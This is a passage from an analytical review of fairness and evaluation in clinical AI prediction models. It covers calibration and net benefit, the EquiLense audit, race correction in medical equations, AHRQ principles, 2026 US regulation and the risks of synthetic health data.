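A model's accuracy can fall after its probabilities are corrected. Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. In a test on 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. When the team corrected its probabilities, the model still ranked the women's risks in the same order, and its AUROC stayed at 0.911. But at a threshold of 10%, its accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. Recall rose from 95% to 98%, while specificity, the share of women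 without cancer whom the model correctly did not flag, fell from 64% to 42%.

As this example shows, a change in calibration alone can change recall. The fall in recall from 25.5% to 18.6% at Stanford in the intensive-care audit therefore does not by itself measure how much worse the model had become at recognizing dying patients.

AUPRC fails the second requirement. It doesn't directly count patients the model correctly predicts won't have the outcome, it depends on how common the outcome is, and it has no clear interpretation. Van Calster and colleagues call it "inadvisable" and think class imbalance gets too much attention. In their view, missing a rare outcome doesn't necessarily do serious harm, and researchers should set the threshold on medical grounds.

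Researchers who favor AUPRC argue that AUROC can be high even when most of a model's alarms are false. The guidance accepts that AUROC is not enough, but recommends supplementing it with a calibration plot, a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit.

Net benefit counts correct alarms and subtracts false ones, weighted by how much harm they do:

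net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold. A threshold of 10% means doctors would accept nine false alarms to catch one true case, so each false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a true case. At the 50% threshold in the Boston test, a false alarm counts as much as a correctly flagged death, so the net benefit is 29 minus 18, or 11 per 1,000 stays. Weighting the two equally is hard to defend if an alarm only prompts a doctor to check the patient again.

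The guidance still supports much of what Röösli and colleagues did, and their main complaint about accuracy remains valid. They reported AUROC, drew calibration plots and gave the equivalent of specificity alongside recall, a pairing the guidance permits as a description. The guidance does not support their use of AUPRC, and it would have required them to choose a threshold for a particular clinical decision.

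### Comparing similar patients

A model can have similar error rates for two groups and still predict very different risks for similar patients. Xu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built an audit tool, EquiLense, to check for this in *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI*. Hernandez-Boussard supervised the work, and the third version of the paper appeared in April 2026. A hospital can apply EquiLense to the predictions of any type of finished model without retraining the model.

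EquiLense reports standard comparisons between groups and adds a new measure, the mean predicted probability difference (MPPD). For each patient in the largest group, such as White patients, the basic version searches for others with nearly the same clinical profile, which can include age, weight, other illnesses and type of surgery. It calculates the absolute difference between the predicted risks in each matched pair, then averages these differences for each group. Another version compares every pair of groups, so White patients need not be the standard.

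Xu and colleagues tried the tool on two models for 59,047 surgical patients aged 50 or over, treated between 2012 and 2022. One model predicted delirium after surgery, which affected 14.9% of patients, and the other predicted readmission within 30 days, which affected 8.8%. Even after the team used SMOTE in training, the delirium model had a recall of 26%, and the readmission model had a recall of 2% despite 91% accuracy. The team built both models to demonstrate the tool, not for use in care.

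The delirium model's predicted risks for matched White patients differed by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points between White patients and matched Asian patients. Leaving race and ethnicity out of the model reduced the differences for most pairs of groups and lowered its AUROC only from 0.78 to 0.77. One exception was the comparison between Black and Native American patients, but the test set had only 32 Native American patients.

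MPPD ignores the direction of each difference and doesn't use the patients' actual outcomes, so the gap of 4.5 points doesn't show which prediction was more accurate or whether the model underestimated Asian patients' risk. Some of the improvement after removing race is also to be expected, because a model without race as an input tends to give closer scores to two patients who match on nearly everything else.

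The team also tested MPPD on two well-known datasets outside medicine, one on reoffending and one on income. It gave the highest scores to Black defendants and to women, the groups that earlier research had identified as disadvantaged. But the team did not try it on a dataset known to be free of bias, so these tests can't show how often it would raise a false alarm. Xu and colleagues present MPPD as a screening tool and say that interpreting a high score requires clinical judgment, because it may reflect bias, poor matching or a real medical difference.

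### Fairness metrics and benefit to patients

In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies published between 2014 and 2024. Only 19 were developed specifically for health care, and only one of those measured clinical utility. Just two of the 63 assessed fairness between individuals, a gap that MPPD addresses.

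Their review criticizes the field for relying heavily on metrics that depend on a threshold. If the threshold has no clinical basis, a gap in recall between groups may mean little, and it may vanish or reverse at another threshold. This applies to several of the group comparisons in EquiLense. Metrics based on AUROC avoid the problem but also require a calibration check, which the 2022 audit included.

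Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that strong overall discrimination does not guarantee equitable performance across groups. A ranking can also be unfair even when the AUROC is high within each group. For example, a model might rank patients perfectly within two equal-sized groups, each with as many deaths as survivors, so that both AUROCs are 1.0. If the model also scores everyone in the second group below everyone in the first, patients who die in the second group rank below survivors in the first, and the overall AUROC is 0.75. That figure can't be calculated from the two group AUROCs because it also depends on comparisons between the groups. A hospital that gave extra care to the patients with the highest scores would serve everyone in the first group before anyone in the second.

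*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2025) proposes measuring how much each group gains from decisions based on a model's predictions. It also criticizes fairness methods that close a gap between groups by making results worse for the better-served group.

For example, suppose a model is tested on two groups of 1,000 patients, with 100 cases of a disease in each and a threshold of 10%. It catches 80 cases in the first group and 60 in the second, with 180 false alarms in each. Its net benefit is 60 per 1,000 in the first group and 40 in the second. A developer could equalize recall by making the model miss 20 more cases in the first group, but this would help nobody in the second. The change would look like an improvement in a test for equal recall, but comparing net benefit would show the loss.

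## Her proposals for developers and health systems

Röösli and colleagues published their COVID-19 commentary in August 2020, when hospitals were discussing whether AI should help allocate scarce ventilators and intensive-care beds. They feared that AI would lend these decisions "a false sense of objectivity and fairness".

They had good evidence that the available models were poor, since the review they cited had used PROBAST to rate all 66 at high or unclear risk of bias. In PROBAST, though, "bias" means flaws in a study's design or analysis that could make a model look better than it is. A model can have such flaws without working worse for any racial group. The common faults were unrepresentative samples, vague reporting and overfitting, in which a model matches its training patients so closely that it predicts poorly for others.

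The cost algorithm supports Röösli and colleagues' warning that leaving race out of a model does not remove bias. They add the example of a model that counts chronic illnesses because these make death from COVID-19 more likely. If a hospital used it to give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, groups with a history of poor care would get fewer because they have more chronic illness, even if every prediction were correct. Better data can't settle whether that is fair. Röösli and colleagues say allocation should not rest on utilitarian grounds alone, but they don't say what a hospital should do when fairness and saving the most lives conflict.

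Hernandez-Boussard and her coauthors mainly proposed a national COVID-19 data resource, along with public code and reporting standards such as MINIMAR. The resource would resemble MIMIC, the intensive-care database from Boston, but draw on diverse sources, and they argued that it could decisively reduce bias. This is plausible, but they cited no evidence that sharing data makes models fairer. Before the 2022 audit, dozens of teams had used a benchmark built on MIMIC without reporting a fairness check.

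### The case against race correction

Race correction is the use of a patient's race to adjust a clinical score or risk estimate. In *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023), Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues oppose it where race stands in for supposed biological differences.

Their main example is kidney function, which doctors estimate from the blood level of a waste product called creatinine. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the old formula raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16% on the theory that they had more muscle and so produced more creatinine. A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys. US patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A patient with an uncorrected estimate of 18 would qualify, but if her record listed her as Black, the formula would return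 20.9 and she would not qualify until her kidneys got worse.

Studies had found different creatinine levels in Black and White patients, but the explanation for the difference was weak because they did not account for other factors such as diet. A national task force removed race from the calculation in 2021.

The same year, a research network removed race from a calculator that helps women decide whether to attempt a vaginal birth after a cesarean. With race included, Black and Hispanic women had half the odds of a recommendation for vaginal birth. The new version uses chronic hypertension instead, which explained the difference in risk. In Moskal's *Q&A* (2023), a Stanford interview, Hernandez-Boussard said that Black and Hispanic patients now have fewer unnecessary cesareans, but she gave no figures.

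Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues also point out that genetic differences within a racial group may be greater than those between groups. That makes race a poor stand-in for genes. Race can still help a model predict an outcome if it correlates with something missing from the record, such as bad housing. The "race-aware" approach in the 2023 paper lets an algorithm use race, together with data on social conditions, to counter inequity. Hernandez-Boussard was more categorical in the interview, where she said it "doesn't make sense to use race in these algorithms".

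One of the paper's race-aware examples, a 2014 change to the US kidney allocation system, does not use race. The system now counts waiting time from a patient's first regular dialysis if that came before the patient joined the transplant list. Minority patients had often spent longer on dialysis before joining, so the change should help them. The gap between Black and White patients in the rate of joining the list narrowed, but the rate fell in every group, so the narrower gap does not show that more Black patients joined.

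The paper calls for more diverse clinical trials, treatment that takes account of patients' circumstances as well as their genes, better education, and standardized collection of social data in health records. Its evidence for education is a 2020 study in which teaching made medical students more aware of health disparities, but this does not show that they later treated patients differently.

Medical societies have moved at different speeds. The American Academy of Pediatrics decided in 2020 to drop race from all its clinical algorithms. *Efforts in Organized Medicine to Eliminate Harmful Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* reports an early 2023 survey that 68 of 204 organizations completed. Of those 68, ten had met their goals for eliminating race-based algorithms, 22 were working on it, and 12 had not considered it.

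In December 2025, Hernandez-Boussard was a panelist on *The Coming Revolution*, a Center for Health Journalism webinar. According to a Clarke County Tribune story that quotes all three panelists, she argued that race makes even less sense as a risk factor since "mixed race" was the fastest-growing category in the 2020 census. In the same story, she called for safeguards on chatbots that people use for mental health advice.

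### Keeping race in the record

Even if a developer leaves race out of a model, an auditor can compare its scores with outcomes for each racial group as long as the hospital records race. The intensive-care model does not use ethnicity, but the 2022 audit could compare ethnic groups because both hospitals had recorded it. Without those records, the predictions would have been the same, but the audit could not have shown which ethnic groups they worked poorly for.

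The separation is harder to keep once developers try to fix a gap between groups. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues suggest adjusting models toward equalized odds, which means the same recall and false alarm rate in every group. Developers often do this by setting a different threshold for each group, which a hospital can apply only if it uses each patient's race.

### Could removing race hurt patients?

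Some researchers object that removing race can make risk estimates less accurate for the patients it is meant to help. Suppose two racial groups of equal size look identical in the record, but 10% of one group and 6% of the other will develop a disease because of an unrecorded exposure. A model that uses race estimates 10% and 6%, while a model without race estimates 8% for everyone. If doctors treat only patients whose estimated risk is above 9%, the higher-risk group would go untreated under the model without race.

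To test lung function, doctors compare how much air a patient breathes out with the amount expected of a healthy person. Older equations set that expected amount lower for Black people, so the same breath looked healthier. In 2023, the American and European respiratory societies endorsed equations without race, partly because doctors were missing lung disease in Black patients. But surgeons hesitate to remove part of a lung from someone whose lungs already look weak. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* cites a study that gave US surgeons hypothetical cases and found that switching to the new equations could cut referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%.

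That is a large drop in access to an operation that can cure patients, but the study measured surgeons' choices, not the accuracy of the equations. If the old equations overstated Black patients' lung health, some of the lost operations would have been too dangerous. Otherwise, the new equations would keep patients from surgery they could have survived.

Other estimates for the same equations are mixed. In modeling studies, Black and Asian lung transplant candidates waited 4.3 days less, while Hispanic and White candidates waited 1.1 days more. Twice as many Black adults qualified for lung impairment payments, but more of them failed the lung test for jobs such as firefighting.

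Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues propose finding the cause behind a racial difference and including that cause in the model. This worked for the birth calculator. In the two-group example, recording the exposure would restore the lost accuracy and separate exposed from unexposed patients within each group. The approach works only if researchers know the cause and hospitals record it, and the social data that the 2023 paper calls for are among the least complete in health records.

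Later guidance favors deciding case by case whether to remove race from a model. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency, concluded in 2024 that the benefits and risks of removing race depend heavily on the clinical context. A panel of 14 experts and stakeholders has since advised against removing it before checking how that would affect the model's purpose. For a decision that a patient and doctor make together, such as whether to have a biopsy, the main worry is unequal accuracy. When patients compete for organs, even accurate predictions can lead to organs being divided unfairly. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) add in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that removing race is not enough, because models still learn from historically biased data.

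### Five principles for an algorithm's life

Hernandez-Boussard also sat on a panel that AHRQ and the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities convened after Congress asked AHRQ about racial bias in clinical algorithms. The panel's recommendations were published in December 2023 in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, by Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues. The panel divided an algorithm's life cycle into five phases and applied five principles to all of them. The phases are formulating the problem, selecting data, developing and validating the algorithm, deploying it, and monitoring it. The table combines some of these phases.

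| Principle | Problem and data | Development and validation | Deployment and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote equity | Make fairer health a goal; check that the data represent the intended patients | Validate the algorithm across populations | Compare outcomes between groups; keep people involved in care decisions |
| Be transparent and explainable | Publish the training patients' race, gender, age and socioeconomic status | Disclose the test data, known biases and attempts to fix them | Tell patients when an algorithm affects their care and how well it works for their group |
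| Engage patients and communities | Ask them which problems an algorithm should address | Put a diverse group of people on the team | Offer alternatives; agree on redress with those harmed |
| State fairness trade-offs | Say whether the aim is equity or profit | Measure errors in each group; explain the choice of threshold | Examine who gets resources and who bears the risks |
| Establish accountability | Assign responsibility for finding and reducing bias | Validate on the affected patients before deployment | Keep an inventory of algorithms; withdraw unfair ones |

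The panel relied heavily on testimony from experts and the public because published evidence was limited. The principles are therefore what specialists agreed on after deliberation, and Chin and colleagues do not test whether health systems that follow them treat patients more fairly.

The proposals also leave developers the hardest choice, which is between conflicting definitions of fairness. Chin and colleagues ask developers to be explicit about which definitions they trade away, but their own article contains such a conflict. They define an unbiased algorithm as one that gives the same score only to patients with the same basic needs, and later suggest measuring demographic parity, which requires selecting the same proportion of every group. If 20% of one group and 10% of another need extra care, an algorithm that picks exactly those patients is unbiased by their definition but violates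 demographic parity.

The panel says unfair algorithms should be withdrawn, but it does not specify how large a gap makes an algorithm unfair or who decides. Its principles also leave open when race may be an input. The panel wants poorer institutions to have support for validation but does not say who would pay.

### US rules in late 2026

Federal rules came closest to what the panel wanted on transparency. From January 2025, certified health record software that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give its users 31 pieces of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and what its known risks were. This information resembles the label that Chin and colleagues wanted regulators to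 require, but it was for the software's users, not patients.

On October 26, 2026, ONC, which runs the certification program, finalized a rule ending this requirement. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the change as a way to reduce burden and support innovation. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the expected savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion. The rule also drops 14 of the program's 60 criteria. Most of it takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, and the rest on January 1, 2027. In early December the labels were still formally required, but developers knew the requirement was about to end.

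A separate federal rule began to apply to health systems' use of algorithms in May 2025, as ACSH's *Are Race-Based Medical Algorithms Scapegoats?* notes. It prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. It also requires health systems to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Searching for race among the inputs works well for race correction, but it would have missed the cost algorithm. It is unclear how actively the government was enforcing the rule in late 2026.

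Much now depends on voluntary action. Duff-Brown (2026), in *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy*, describes a discussion of voluntary certification, "why voluntary means uneven", and the cost of good oversight for rural hospitals. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, wants health systems themselves to demand transparency from vendors. He offers sample contract clauses, with a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems, and criteria for keeping race or ancestry in a model. A large hospital group can probably insist on these contract clauses more easily than a rural clinic can.

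### Synthetic data and synthetic trust

Developers who lack data on patients from some groups can try to fill the gap with synthetic data, which are artificial patient records that imitate the statistics of real ones. Hospitals can also share synthetic data without releasing anyone's actual record. In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) warn that such records can make a dataset look larger and more diverse than it is. They use "synthetic trust" to mean unwarranted confidence in models trained on synthetic data.

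Their example is a developer who generates 1,000 synthetic records from ten Native American people. If three of the ten have diabetes, the estimated rate is 30%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If 300 of the 1,000 synthetic records show diabetes, a standard calculation gives an interval of 27% to 33%. The narrower interval makes the estimate look precise, although the developer has no new information about Native American patients.

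Koul and colleagues see other dangers too. A generator may drop rare conditions or invent links between traits. When it learns from very few patients, it may also copy unusual combinations that identify a real person. If developers keep training new models on the output of old ones, rare cases gradually disappear. The proposed safeguards follow a model from its data to its use:

- When generating data, developers should document the method, the ratio of synthetic to real records and any missing groups, such as patients with the most advanced kidney disease. Clinicians should look for implausible records.
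- During development, they should test how far performance drops on real patients, track how much each prediction depends on synthetic records, and check that the data keep at least 80% of the real data's diversity.
- After deployment, hospitals should test whether anyone could identify a real patient, compare accuracy with real outcomes, and flag predictions that rely on synthetic features for more than half their weight.

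Koul and colleagues also suggest three limits for judging synthetic trust: at most 10% divergence from the real data's distribution, at most a 5% loss of sensitivity (recall) in underrepresented groups, and at most a 1% risk of reidentification. They introduce each limit with "eg", and neither derive it nor cite a source. The first two are also hard to apply. There are many measures of divergence, and the one the paper recommends elsewhere, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is not a percentage. A 5% loss of recall could mean a fall from 80% to 75% or to 76%. If four of the ten Native American patients had the outcome, recall could change only in steps of 25 percentage points, so nobody could check the limit in the group that most needs it.

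Koul and colleagues recommend SMOTE, which generates synthetic data, as one remedy for rare cases, but it did not help in the 2022 audit.

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, set out more exactly when the method can work. For training, the test is whether

*L*(model trained on real and synthetic data) < *L*(model trained on real data alone)

where *L* is the error on the patients whom the model will serve. The synthetic records can be expected to help with missing groups only if their source contains relevant information that the original data lack. A generator trained on the same records may smooth a model's predictions, but it can't add what those records leave out. Recent studies found that it did about as well as simply repeating real records, or slightly better.

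Outside data can help. Kulynych and colleagues describe work on diagnostic images in which researchers trained a generator on external collections, including unlabeled images from the site where the model would be used. The resulting models were more consistent across demographic groups. Developers also need data from real patients in the target population to measure *L*. A few hundred such patients at a hospital are too few for training but may be enough to test whether the synthetic records helped. The ten Native American patients would be too few for training or testing.

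These conditions are less restrictive than Koul and colleagues' position that the limitations of synthetic data make them unfit for high-stakes clinical models, though the two papers agree on the need for outside data and real-world testing. Kulynych and colleagues are stricter about sharing data. If a synthetic dataset gives accurate answers to enough different questions, an attacker can use those answers to reconstruct most of the original records. A hospital therefore has to decide in advance which analyses the data must support and accept that others may be wrong. Koul and colleagues' limits include low divergence and a low risk of reidentification, but achieving one makes the other harder to achieve.

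In *Rethinking Trust in Synthetic Health Data*, Declerck, Kalra and colleagues (2026) draw on seven European projects and find no consensus on how to balance statistical similarity, clinical usefulness and privacy when measuring the quality of synthetic data. European institutions are also unsure when synthetic records count as anonymous under data protection law. They are especially cautious about rare diseases and small groups of patients, where real data are scarcest.
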